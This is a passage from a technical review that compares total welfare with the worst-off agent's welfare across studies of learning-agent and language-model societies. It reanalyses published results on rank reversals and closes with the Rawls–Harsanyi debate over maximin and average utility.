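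Ajmeri and colleagues' results table shows that majority voting had the highest average only in the casual society, where it came second on fairness. In their closing discussion, however, they say that it had the highest average and the lowest fairness in the cautious society.

The results depend on utilities that the researchers assigned to reflect the survey answers. The Elessar agents used utilities of the same kind to make their decisions. The simulation shows that a score combining the sum with the worst regret can do well on both measures, but it does not show that real users would experience the outcomes this way.

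### Rewarding agents for raising the minimum

The learning agents in the berry harvest have no such formula for choosing actions. Woodgate and colleagues compared their Rawlsian agents, called RAWL·E, with a baseline society trained without the bonus or penalty tied to the minimum. Besides the allotments, they tested a "capabilities" scenario in which tall agents can harvest only from trees and short agents only from the ground. The table gives averages over the 2,000 test episodes.

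| Scenario and quantity | Minimum, baseline | Minimum, RAWL·E | Total, baseline | Total, RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allotments, well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Allotments, berries eaten | 3.79 | 4.50 | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Capabilities, well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 35.25 | 37.05 |
| Capabilities, berries eaten | 3.62 | 3.98 | 16.52 | 16.96 |

The RAWL·E society scores higher in every comparison, so the minimum and the total never rank the societies differently. On the allotments, total well-being rose by 8.30 and the minimum by 3.64, so the worst-off agent received about 44% of the gain. The paper's text gives the baseline total as 20.60, but that is the number of berries the RAWL·E society ate. The table gives the baseline total as 51.50, which matches the reported effect size.

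The behaviour of the RAWL·E agents is consistent with their societies' higher minimum experience. Woodgate and colleagues counted a pattern of behaviour as a norm once 90% of the agents had adopted it. One norm in the RAWL·E societies was to throw a berry when the agent's own health was high and a neighbour's well-being was low. RAWL·E agents also used such cooperative norms more often than agents in the baseline societies did. Throwing berries cannot by itself explain the higher total welfare, because it only moves well-being from one agent to another.

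The evidence is weaker for berries eaten, because no difference in the minimum or the total was significant at the 1% level. Woodgate and colleagues still cite higher consumption in their summary as the sign that social welfare improved, although their evidence for a higher total comes from the well-being index.

The significance tests are hard to interpret. If the sample were 2,000 independent episodes per society, the difference of 0.71 in minimum berries on the allotments would be more than eight standard errors, given the published standard deviations, and so highly significant. Yet a smaller effect, on the length of episodes, did reach significance. The researchers plot well-being and berries over the 50 time steps of an episode, and a test that used those steps as its sample would roughly match these results. But successive steps are not independent, so neither the significant nor the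 nonsignificant results are reliable.

It is also somewhat unclear which penalty the agents learned from. The paper's text ties the penalty to missed chances to raise the minimum, but its equation deducts 0.4 whenever the minimum falls. Health declines constantly, so under the equation an agent could lose points for a fall it could not prevent.

The larger limitation for comparing the two measures is that no society in this experiment trained on the total. The baseline agents earned points for throwing berries, but none for raising the group's total. The results suggest that a maximin bonus can improve both measures over ordinary rewards, but they cannot show whether a utilitarian bonus would have produced a higher total, or how much the worst-off agent would have lost.

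### Six reversals among ten pairs

Woodgate and Ajmeri made that comparison in another version of the berry harvest, where each agent can collect berries of only one colour and some colours are more plentiful. They trained five societies. Egoistic agents pursue only their own rewards. Utilitarian, maximin and egalitarian agents also receive a signal that shows whether the group's total, minimum or equality, respectively, has improved, worsened or stayed the same. The fifth society uses PriENE, a method that averages the signals from several principles. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps and recorded the berries each agent had accumulated by the end.

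| Society | Minimum | Total | Maximum | Gini index | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 2.06 | 69.12 | 35.48 | 0.43 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarian | 1.96 | 77.14 | 42.90 | 0.48 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 2.09 | 79.51 | 37.95 | 0.42 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarian | 3.23 | 65.82 | 29.28 | 0.38 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 2.81 | 78.64 | 35.00 | 0.37 | 106.85 |

Six of the ten pairs of societies are rank reversals. The egalitarian society has the highest minimum and the lowest total, so it forms a reversal with each of the other four. The other two reversals are between PriENE and the maximin society, and between the egoistic and utilitarian societies.

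Moving from the egalitarian to the maximin-trained society gains 13.69 berries in total and costs the worst-off agent 1.14, or about 12 berries of total for each berry of minimum. The terms vary greatly between pairs:

| Higher minimum | Higher total | Difference in minimum | Difference in total | Total lost per berry of minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriENE | Maximin | 0.72 | 0.87 | 1.2 |
| Egalitarian | Egoistic | 1.17 | 3.30 | 2.8 |
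| Egalitarian | Utilitarian | 1.27 | 11.32 | 8.9 |
| Egalitarian | Maximin | 1.14 | 13.69 | 12.0 |
| Egalitarian | PriENE | 0.42 | 12.82 | 30.5 |
| Egoistic | Utilitarian | 0.10 | 8.02 | 80.2 |

Choosing PriENE over the maximin society raises minimum experience by about a third and lowers total welfare by 1%. Moving from PriENE to the egalitarian society raises the minimum by another 0.42 but lowers the total by 16%. Someone who gives some weight to both measures might well accept the first trade and reject the second.

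These figures are preliminary means, and Woodgate and Ajmeri give no intervals for them. The maximin society's minimum is only 0.03 higher than the egoistic society's, which is too small a difference to support any conclusion without knowing the variation between runs. The reversal between the egoistic and utilitarian societies depends on a difference of 0.10 in the minimum, and the one between PriENE and maximin depends on a difference of about 1% in the total. The four reversals that involve the egalitarian society have larger gaps on both measures, but they all depend on that one society's results. If those results came from a single training run, another run might give different ones.

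Woodgate and Ajmeri claim that PriENE reduces inequality more than egalitarianism, produces a higher minimum experience than maximin, and produces a higher total than utilitarianism. The table supports all three claims as stated. But each claim compares PriENE with the society that received a signal for that measure, which often was not the society that scored best on it. The egalitarian society has a higher minimum than PriENE, and the maximin society has a higher total. PriENE has the lowest Gini index, but only by 0.01.

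Woodgate (2025) makes a broader version of the claim in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, a summary of her doctoral work, where she says that PriENE societies have higher fairness and sustainability than societies with single principles. PriENE leads on the Gini index and episode length, but it comes second on the minimum and the total, and fourth on the maximum, which is one of the original study's measures of sustainability. "A good compromise across the measures" would describe these results better than "higher".

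### Why training on a measure may not maximise it

The maximin society had only the third-highest minimum and the utilitarian society only the third-highest total, partly because each signal, like the RAWL·E bonus, ignores the size of a change. The ordinary rewards that agents earn for looking after themselves may also outweigh the signal.

The signals also differ in how often they tell an agent anything. Suppose four agents have 1, 2, 10 and 11 berries, and each berry counts as one point. The richest agent can throw a berry to the agent that has 2, or pick another for itself:

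| Action | Result | Utilitarian signal | Maximin signal | Egalitarian signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw a berry | (1, 3, 10, 10) | None | None | Positive |
| Pick a berry | (1, 2, 10, 12) | Positive | None | Negative |

The maximin signal gives no feedback in either case because the poorest agent still has 1 berry. An agent that receives this signal learns only from the few actions that affect whoever is worst off at that moment. The egalitarian signal adds up every agent's distance from the average. This sum falls from 18 to 16 after the throw and rises to 19 after the pick, so the signal encourages sharing in general and discourages rich agents from gathering more. That would fit the results for the egalitarian society, which had the highest minimum, the lowest total and the lowest maximum. Woodgate and Ajmeri did not test this explanation.

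The maximin society's high total may be partly due to its longer episodes, because agents that survive longer can gather more. Dividing each society's total by its average episode length gives about 0.77 berries per step for the utilitarian society, 0.75 for maximin, 0.74 for PriENE, 0.73 for egoism and 0.69 for egalitarianism. The utilitarian society gathered berries fastest, but its episodes were shorter than the maximin society's.

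Training directly on total welfare can fail for another reason. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), agents trained on a utilitarian objective levelled off at about 40 apples in total, while agents trained on a fairness objective reached about 120. The paper's explanation is that a utilitarian agent is rewarded for other agents' gains whatever it does, so it has trouble learning which of its own actions helped. The fairness objective gives much less weight to others' rewards, which makes the agent's own contribution easier to detect.

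Choosing among trained agents adds another source of error. Researchers usually try many settings and keep the one that scores best in trial runs, but its score may have been partly luck. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) chose one setting for a group of agents by its total and another by its Nash welfare, then trained both again from scratch. The setting with the best total in the trial runs now produced fewer apples (1,405) than the other (1,710). The margins of error were wide (316 and 499), so the second setting may not be better.

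*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) provides a more direct test by optimising the same system once for total welfare and once for minimum experience. Its ten agents follow programs written by a language model and play Cleanup, a game in which apples stop growing unless somebody cleans a polluted river. An agent gains 1 point for eating an apple and loses 1 for using the cleaning beam. All the agents run the same program, which can give them different roles. In the main method, a second language model rewrites the instructions, feedback and helper functions for the model that writes the programs, and keeps the changes that raise the chosen measure. A simpler method changes only the instructions. The table converts the published efficiency scores into totals for an episode of 1,000 steps.

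| Method and program-writing model | Optimised for total: total | Optimised for total: minimum | Optimised for minimum: total | Optimised for minimum: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rewriting, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3,200 | −211 | 3,160 | 290 |
| Full rewriting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3,120 | −196 | 2,570 | 179 |
| Instructions only, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,340 | −149 | 1,760 | 143 |
| Instructions only, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,040 | −164 | −630 | −147 |

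Optimising for the minimum produced the higher minimum in all four cases, and optimising for the total produced the higher total in three. How much the total fell when the minimum rose varied widely. With full rewriting and Gemini, the minimum rose by 501 points and the total fell by only 40. With instructions only and Sonnet, the minimum rose by 17 and the total fell by 1,670. In one of those runs, every agent cleaned and none ate.

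The exception is the instructions-only method with Gemini, where optimising for the minimum also gave the higher average total. If there were two runs, the published average and maximum imply totals of about 2,760 and 760, so the higher average depends on one good run. Even the main experiments had only two runs for each combination of model and objective.

The programs show why optimising for the minimum could reduce total welfare only slightly. When Gallego's system optimised for the total, it assigned some agents to clean all the time, and those agents lost points throughout the episode. When it optimised for the minimum, three of the four runs produced a cleaning rota. In the fourth, all the agents switched between cleaning and eating together. A rota spreads the lost points among the agents without reducing the amount of cleaning, provided that the program can coordinate it. Gallego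 attributes Sonnet's larger loss of total welfare to its greater difficulty in writing such programs.

Because one program controls all the agents, no agent can refuse its turn. These results therefore show what central coordination can achieve. Agents that each learn to pursue their own reward may not reach the same outcomes.

### Reversals among independently trained agents

Mohamed and colleagues trained each agent separately, and they report both measures with 95% intervals from eight new training runs. They mainly asked whether agents can cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. Agents in some groups saw the true rewards, while those in others estimated them from what they would have earned themselves in another agent's position. The agents also had different social preferences. A benevolent agent gains reward when the others' average outcome rises, and an inequity-averse agent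 loses reward when outcomes are unequal.

In their version of the river game, cleaning costs nothing directly but takes time away from eating. The table compares the benevolent agents that saw true rewards with the inequity-averse group that had the highest minimum:

| Agents | Benevolent: total | Benevolent: minimum | Inequity-averse: total | Inequity-averse: minimum | Total lost per apple of minimum |
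|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,010 ± 19 | 0 | 820 ± 37 | 216 ± 32 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1,530 ± 289 | 0 | 1,353 ± 93 | 252 ± 23 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 2,609 ± 298 | 0 | 1,069 ± 116 | 116 ± 18 | 13.2 |

The two measures give different rankings at every group size. With five agents, the intervals for the totals overlap, so the benevolent group may not produce more, but the difference in the minimum is clear. With three and seven agents, the intervals are well apart on both measures, so these are the most secure reversals in the learning experiments described here.

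Among the five benevolent agents, the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning while the richest ate a third of the apples. If the agents took turns in these roles, none would necessarily end up with a low score. Mohamed and colleagues averaged each agent's score over many episodes before taking the minimum, so a minimum of zero means the same agent ate no apples in any episode.

A high minimum does not always indicate concern for others. In a second game, apples grow back more slowly when few remain nearby, and seven agents must avoid eating too many. Ordinary self-interested agents had a total of 211 and a minimum of 28. Benevolent agents with true rewards had a total of 657, but one agent took about 560 of it and the minimum was below 1. The highest minimum, 31, came from control agents that had no information about the others and received only a rescaled version of their own rewards.

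A higher minimum is not always attractive either. In a third game, three of five agents must hold a lever, losing 1 point each, before the other two can leave through a door and gain 10 each. If the same three always hold the lever, the total is 17 and the minimum is −1. If nobody holds it, both are 0, so a society in which nobody ever escapes ranks higher under maximin.

Mohamed and colleagues found a better alternative by giving each agent a record of everyone's results in earlier episodes and reducing its reward for gains made while it was ahead. The lever duty then moved between agents, and the society reached a total of 13.1 and a minimum of 1.3, both higher than with doing nothing. Compared with fixed roles, this approach loses about 1.7 points of total welfare for each point gained in minimum experience.

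### What benchmark studies report

Studies of these games usually report a total or an average, often with a measure of inequality, but seldom include the minimum among their main results. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of social-dilemma games for testing learning agents, provides baselines trained on individual rewards and on a common reward, and its own metrics of cooperative and competitive behaviour. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) bases its main comparison on total apples eaten and the Gini index.

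A common set of four metrics goes back to Perolat and colleagues in 2017:

- **Efficiency:** the total reward per time step.
- **Equality:** one minus the Gini index.
- **Sustainability:** how late in the episode agents collect their rewards, on average.
- **Peace:** how many agents are active at a time, and not temporarily out of the game because another agent has hit them with a beam.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) also evaluates episodes with four social metrics, including equality. Gallego uses the standard set and adds the minimum, which can show losses that equality misses. In the run where every agent cleaned and none ate, equality was a perfect 1.00 even though the agents lost an average of 287 points each. Equality can also fall below zero when some agents have negative scores, as it did in several of Gallego's experiments.

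Some studies report details that help explain a low minimum. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* measures how evenly agents share the work as well as the rewards, which would reveal a split between cleaners and eaters. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) breaks down its results by type of agent, including average reward and how often agents fire at one another. This shows whether one type is at a disadvantage, but a type's average can still hide one badly off member.

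When a study gives only the average and the Gini index, a reader can at least work out a range for the minimum. For n agents with a positive average score μ and a Gini index G, the minimum lies between

μ × (1 − nG) and μ × (1 − nG/(n − 1)).

The range runs from the case of one poor agent among equals to that of one rich agent among equals. For the baseline society on the allotments, with four agents, an average well-being of 12.9 and a Gini index of 0.20, the range is about 2.6 to 9.4, and the published minimum was 7.18. The formula is exact for a single outcome vector but approximate for averages over many runs. The range widens quickly as groups grow. With ten agents and a Gini index of only 0.10, the worst-off agent could have anything from nothing to 89% of the average.

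## Reading results from societies of language-model agents

Rank reversals were common among the learning agents in Cleanup and the berry harvest, but *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark for language models, has almost none. It tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes decisions between two players. In 90% of these scenarios, the same outcome is best by both the total and the minimum, mostly because of the choice of games.

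### Six symmetric games

Cobben and colleagues began with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of about 1,600 risks. They had GPT-5.1 select the risks that involve strategic interaction, match them to simple games, and write a story and payoffs for each match. In one story, two rival defence ministers each decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons. The tested model reads the story from one minister's side, without numerical payoffs, and recommends an action. It then advises the other minister separately. The model succeeds if its two recommendations together produce the outcome with the highest total payoff.

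| Game | What makes it difficult | Scenarios | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each player gains by defecting | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, but it is a disaster if neither does | 379 | 77% |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperation is best, but risky if the other player doesn't join in | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | The players must match without talking | 180 | 80% |
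| Battle of the Sexes | One player has to accept the other's favourite option | 141 | 47% |
| No Conflict | The same option is best for both | 28 | 100% |

Overall, the models missed the best outcome in 39% of cases. Cobben and colleagues use only the total in their main results because the minimum and the Nash product, a measure that multiplies the players' gains, nearly always agree with it. The three measures differ only in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. An invented set of payoffs shows how:

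| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | (5, 5) | 10 | 5 |
| Only one swerves | (8, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Neither swerves | (−10, −10) | −20 | −10 |

If one driver goes straight while the other swerves, the first gets 3 points more and the second 3 points fewer than if both had swerved. The total is the same in both cases, but the minimum is higher when both swerve. If the driver who goes straight got 9 points instead of 8, the total would be higher when only one swerves, and the two measures would rank the two outcomes in opposite order.

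In 61% of the Chicken scenarios, the total is highest when both drivers swerve, and in another 33% that outcome ties for the highest total. In the remaining 6.1%, about 23 scenarios or 1.5% of the benchmark, the total is highest when only one driver swerves.

The choice of measure still affects individual models' scores in Chicken. Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded in 54% of these scenarios by the total but 40% by the minimum, because an outcome where only one side gives way counts as a success by the total when it ties for the highest total. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 92% by the total and 97% by the minimum. Such differences cancel out across models, so the average is 77% by both measures.

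The overall averages in Cobben and colleagues' tables are easier to misread. They are 61% for the total and 68% for the minimum, but the first weights each game by its number of scenarios and the second weights all six games equally. With the same weights, both are 61%.

Cobben and colleagues also checked whether the results depend on the exact payoffs GPT-5.1 wrote. They redrew the payoffs many times while keeping each player's order of preference. The outcome with the highest total changed in 67% of draws for Chicken and never for the other games. But for the Prisoner's Dilemma, they kept only payoffs where mutual cooperation has a higher total than exploitation. All 490 original scenarios meet that condition, but the instructions to GPT-5.1 did not require it, and payoffs of 10, 4, 1 and 0 would violate it. The agreement between the measures in this game therefore depends on which payoffs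 GPT-5.1 wrote.

### What symmetry leaves out

In an exactly symmetric two-player game, swapping the players' choices swaps their payoffs. Players who make the same choice therefore get the same payoff, so the total is twice the minimum and both measures rank these outcomes the same way. The measures can disagree about two outcomes only if the players choose differently in at least one of them.

Cobben and colleagues chose symmetric games to separate the decision to cooperate from differences in power or information. This makes sense for studying cooperation, but it removes one of the main causes of rank reversals, which is that some agents have more at stake or get more from the same resources. Suppose the first player in a Prisoner's Dilemma represents three times as many people as the second, so its payoffs are three times as large:

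| Outcome | Equal players | Total | Minimum | Unequal players | Total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (3, 3) | 6 | 3 | (9, 3) | 12 | 3 |
| First exploits second | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | (15, 0) | 15 | 0 |
| Second exploits first | (0, 5) | 5 | 0 | (0, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Both defect | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | (3, 1) | 4 | 1 |

Each player still ranks the four outcomes in the same order, so the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. But with any multiplier above 1.5, the total is highest when the larger player exploits the smaller one, while the minimum is highest when both cooperate. Cobben and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to asymmetric versions of these games, since individual and collective interests still conflict. Their findings on how often models cooperate may carry over, but the agreement between the two measures does not.

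Unequal results also appear when different models play each other. Claude 4.5 Opus reached mutual cooperation in 98% of Prisoner's Dilemmas against itself, but the rate was about 44 percentage points lower against the other models. Since Opus rarely defected, it must usually have been the exploited player when mutual cooperation failed.

The payoffs also leave out bystanders, such as the patients in a scenario where two psychiatrists each decide whether to rush them through the consent process for a drug trial.

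Counting successes can also hide differences in how total and minimum rank models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both models rarely reached mutual cooperation, DeepSeek V3.2 in 8% of scenarios and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. DeepSeek ended in mutual defection in 65% of scenarios and Grok in 91%, and in nearly all the rest one agent exploited the other. If every scenario had payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DeepSeek would have the higher average total (3.1 against 2.3) and Grok the higher average minimum (0.97 against 0.89).

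An intervention can likewise improve the average while making the worst outcome more common. Cobben and colleagues told six models that the other player had signed a binding contract to make the cooperative choice. The overall success rate rose by 3 points, but crashes in Chicken rose from 6% to 38%, because models that expected the other driver to swerve often went straight. Recommendations from a trusted mediator raised the success rate by 31 points.

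### A model that allocates work

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, studied a setting with lasting differences between agents. A language model, the allocator, assigns question-answering and mathematics tasks to 12 smaller models of varying ability. If a recipient fails, the allocator can give the task to another recipient. Each of the 63 simulated instances has 50 tasks, grouped so that the same recipients tend to do well throughout.

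The benchmark measures efficiency as the number of successes divided by the cost of the answers, with longer answers costing more. It measures fairness as one minus the Gini index of how many tasks each recipient gets, on the assumption that more work means more welfare. The overall score multiplies the two. Shi and colleagues tested 20 models and several simple rules:

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
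|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Kimi-K2 (fairest model) | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (most efficient model) | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Recipient with the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Recipients with the highest returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

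Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a "strong default utilitarian orientation". All 20 models spread the work less evenly than random choice. But if they were trying to maximise efficiency, they did it poorly, since the simple rule of favouring recipients with the highest returns was far more efficient than any model. Shi and colleagues explain this partly by noting that some models relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on how they performed. An unequal allocation may therefore reflect poor judgement about who is productive rather than a preference for a higher total.

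Prompts could make the allocations more equal. Shi and colleagues tried four kinds on the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring models:

| Prompt | Average change in fairness | Average change in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for equal distribution | +0.08 | −7.28 |
| Penalty for inequality | +0.08 | −6.26 |
| Evidence and appeals to social norms | +0.03 | −2.69 |
| Fairness as a value in itself | +0.02 | −1.03 |

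Individual models responded very differently. The threat of a penalty raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness by 0.23 and lowered its efficiency by 17.92, while the promise of a reward improved DeepSeek-V3-0324 on both. When DeepSeek-V3 could write only one sentence of reasoning before choosing, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. An evaluator should therefore treat these results as describing a model with a particular prompt, not the model's fixed preferences.

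The fairness score, like any Gini index, does not show how the worst-off recipient fared. It is 0.75 if three of the 12 recipients get no tasks and the other nine get 8 each, and it is also 0.75 if six get 3 each and six get 9 each. At DeepSeek-V3-0324's average fairness of 0.594, the recipient with the least work could have had anything from no tasks to about 56% of the average.

The efficiency score also differs from total welfare. If each task is worth one point of welfare to whoever receives it, total welfare is the number of assignments. When a recipient fails and the allocator reassigns the task, total welfare rises, although the failure lowers efficiency. The benchmark compares a group's productivity with how evenly it shares work, so its results cannot show whether a model prefers the total or the minimum of the recipients' welfare.

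### Debates over patients

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* does report a total and a minimum. In each simulated case, two language-model agents debate for three rounds how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and surgery among eight patients. One agent receives passages from a philosophical work, such as Mill's *Utilitarianism* or Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. The other either receives no ethical guidance or is told to discriminate by characteristics such as race, age and income. The 600 debates cover every combination of 50 groups of patients, six ethical theories and two kinds of opponent.

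A patient's score is the share of the resources they need that they receive in any amount. The minimum is the lowest of the eight scores. The total, called expected survival gain, multiplies each score by the patient's chance of survival and adds up the results. The table shows the guided agent's final proposals when its opponent had no ethical guidance:

| Theory given to the agent | Total | Minimum |
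|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.170 | 0.504 |
| Egalitarian | 5.107 | 0.673 |
| Rawlsian | 4.938 | 0.668 |
| Prioritarian (extra weight for the worse off) | 5.541 | 0.743 |
| Care ethics (priority for dependency and relationships) | 5.395 | 0.703 |

Two of the ten pairs are rank reversals, because utilitarian guidance led to a higher total but a lower minimum than either egalitarian or Rawlsian guidance. But prioritarian guidance had the best result on both measures, so choosing the best guidance required no trade-off between them. As with the learning agents, aiming at a measure did not ensure the best score on it. The Rawlsian agent had only the fourth-highest minimum, and the utilitarian agent had only the third-highest total.

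The reversals may arise because only the total is weighted by survival chances, rather than from a conflict between the sum and the minimum of the same scores. Suppose one patient has a 90% chance of survival and another has a 20% chance. Changing their scores from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.5, 0.75) raises the minimum from 0.25 to 0.5 and the plain sum from 1 to 1.25, but lowers the weighted total from 0.725 to 0.6. An evaluator would also need the plain sum to tell whether a reversal comes from the distribution of care or from the weights.

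There are other reasons for caution:

- **Untested differences.** The significance tests compare the two debaters, not the ethical theories, so the gap of 0.063 between the utilitarian and egalitarian totals could be noise.
- **Token amounts.** Because any amount of a resource counts as meeting a need, an agent could raise the minimum by giving a patient a very small dose.
- **Unexplained totals.** If survival chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the paper describes, the total would average only about 4 even if every need were met. The published totals are higher, so the simulation may have used other settings.

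The published results also give a separate score for each agent's proposal, although a hospital could carry out only one. When the Rawlsian agent faced a discriminatory opponent, its final proposals had an average minimum of 0.593, while the opponent's had 0.061. The worst-off patient's outcome would therefore depend mainly on whose proposal the hospital adopted. Debate also does not always improve the proposals. In one published example, the agents ended by allocating more of a medicine than the hospital had, and the minimum fell from 0.50 in the guided agent's first proposal to 0.25.

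### Shared resources

GovSim, the fishing simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, shaped how researchers report results from language-model societies that share a resource. Three simple ways for its five agents to fish a full lake show what its metrics capture:

| Catches | Lake after a year | Total catch | Equality (1 − Gini) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent takes 10 tons a month | Full | 600 | 1 | 120 |
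| One agent takes 50 tons a month, the others none | Full | 600 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Each agent takes 20 tons in the first month | Collapsed | 100 | 1 | 20 |

GovSim's survival metrics measure only the lake's condition, so they are equally good in the first two societies, although four agents in the second catch nothing. The equality metric reflects that difference, but it is the same in the first and third societies, whose minimums differ by 100 tons. The second society, which preserves the lake, has a higher total than the third but a lower minimum, so the two measures rank these societies in opposite order.

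Later studies have mostly kept GovSim's metrics. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) uses the same six. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* combines five into one score and gives equality a weight of only one-eighth. If two societies differed only in equality, with one at 1 and the other at 0.2, their scores would differ by 0.1.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* reports near-perfect equality when four agents have the same power over a shared resource. In three versions with a dominant agent, equality fell by an average of 4.1%, 10.2% and 20.5%. Results in the most unequal version varied widely by model. With o3, equality fell by 4.2%, and the dominant agent took about a fifth of the remaining resource. With GPT-4o-mini, equality fell by 44.8%, and the dominant agent took 95.5%. If equality here is one minus the Gini index, as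 in GovSim, the poorest GPT-4o-mini agent had at most about 40% of the average payoff.

Results for particular positions can also show who is worst off. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) follows the budgets of farming and fishing households that depend on a shared flow of water. Downstream households fell much further into debt in one version of the model than in another where the designer had specified the payoffs in more detail. Central allocation of the water sustained the community but increased inequality between households. An evaluator who saw only the community's survival or its average budget would miss the downstream households' debts.

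## Weighing the moral case for each measure

An evaluator who learns that downstream households are in debt while their community survives still has to decide how much those debts matter. John Rawls and John Harsanyi both approached questions of this kind by asking which society a person would choose without knowing their own place in it. Rawls concluded that the person would protect the worst-off position, while Harsanyi concluded that they would choose the society with the highest average welfare.

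### Rawls's original position

Rawls called this imaginary choice the original position. His argument runs as follows:

1. People who want to advance their own interests have to agree on principles for the basic institutions of their society.
2. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance". Nobody knows their own social position, talents or special interests, so nobody can favour principles that suit them.
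3. They pick from a list of the main conceptions of justice in social and political philosophy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains.
4. They have no evidence about how likely they are to end up in any position, and Rawls thinks they should not make up probabilities.
5. They therefore compare the worst positions and choose Rawls's two principles. The first guarantees equal basic liberties. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged, a condition that Rawls calls the difference principle.

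Not knowing the odds is not enough to justify maximin. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four criteria for choosing without probabilities, and they disagree about the running example, where A = (10, 10, 10, 10), B = (6, 14, 16, 20) and C = (1, 25, 25, 25):

| Criterion | Best society | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's principle of indifference | C | It has the highest average if every position is equally likely |
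| Wald's maximin | A | It has the highest minimum |
| Savage's minimax regret | C | No position is more than 9 points below the same position elsewhere, compared with 11 in B and 15 in A |
| Hurwicz's criterion | A, B or C | The choice depends on the weights given to the best and worst positions |

Under Hurwicz's criterion, C comes first if the weight on the worst position is below 0.5, B comes first if it is between 0.5 and about 0.71, and A comes first if it is higher.

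Rawls accepted that maximin is not a sensible rule for every uncertain choice. In *A Theory of Justice*, he argued that it suits situations where the chooser cannot estimate probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could face an unacceptable outcome under the alternatives. These conditions favour A if an agent needs 8 points to keep working and has little use for more, because A is the only one of the three societies where every agent has enough. They no longer favour A if an agent can manage with 1 point and make good use of 25.

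He also argued that people should agree only to principles they could live by in whatever position they turned out to hold. He thought it harder for the worst-off to accept a poor life so that others could gain than for the better-off to give up some of their gains.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things", and said that his reasons for the first did not depend on the second. One such reason is that maximin requires less information, because nobody has to measure everyone's gains. If the reasons are independent, showing that maximin is a bad rule for personal decisions does not refute it as a standard of fairness.

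### Harsanyi's equal chance

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, kept the thought experiment but replaced maximin with expected utility. He imagined an observer with an equal chance, 1/n, of taking the place of each of a society's n members. The observer's expected utility is the society's average utility. If scores count as utilities, the average is 10 in A, 14 in B and 19 in C, so the observer chooses C.

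Rawls objected that the observer has no evidence for these probabilities. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using probabilities, at least implicitly. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If you choose the first, you are acting as if the candidate has at least an even chance of winning. Similarly, someone who follows maximin behind the veil is acting as if they were almost certain to be the worst-off person.

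In the running example, we can calculate how pessimistic an observer would have to be to rank A first. Let p be the observer's chance of being the worst-off agent, with the rest divided equally among the other three positions. If all four positions were equally likely, p would be 25%. The expected score is 10 in A, 16.7 − 10.7p in B and 25 − 24p in C. All three are equal when p is 62.5%. The observer ranks them C, B, A when p is lower than that, and A, B, C when it is higher.

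Harsanyi also offered a purely moral reading of the equal chances, as a way of giving everyone's interests the same weight. The observer then needs no evidence about the odds. But someone who already thinks the interests of the worse off should have more weight has no reason to accept this reading.

Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem assumes that each person follows expected utility theory when choosing between risky options, that the evaluator does too, and that the evaluator is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. Under these assumptions, which do not include a veil of ignorance, the evaluator must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

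Because the evaluator is indifferent whenever everyone else is, the value V of an option can depend only on each person's expected utility. A coin toss between options with utilities u and v gives each person the average of their two utilities, so its value is V((u + v)/2). But an evaluator who follows expected utility theory must also value the toss at the average of V(u) and V(v). The same holds for lotteries with any other odds, which is possible only if V is a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant. The weights are equal if exchanging people's names makes no difference.

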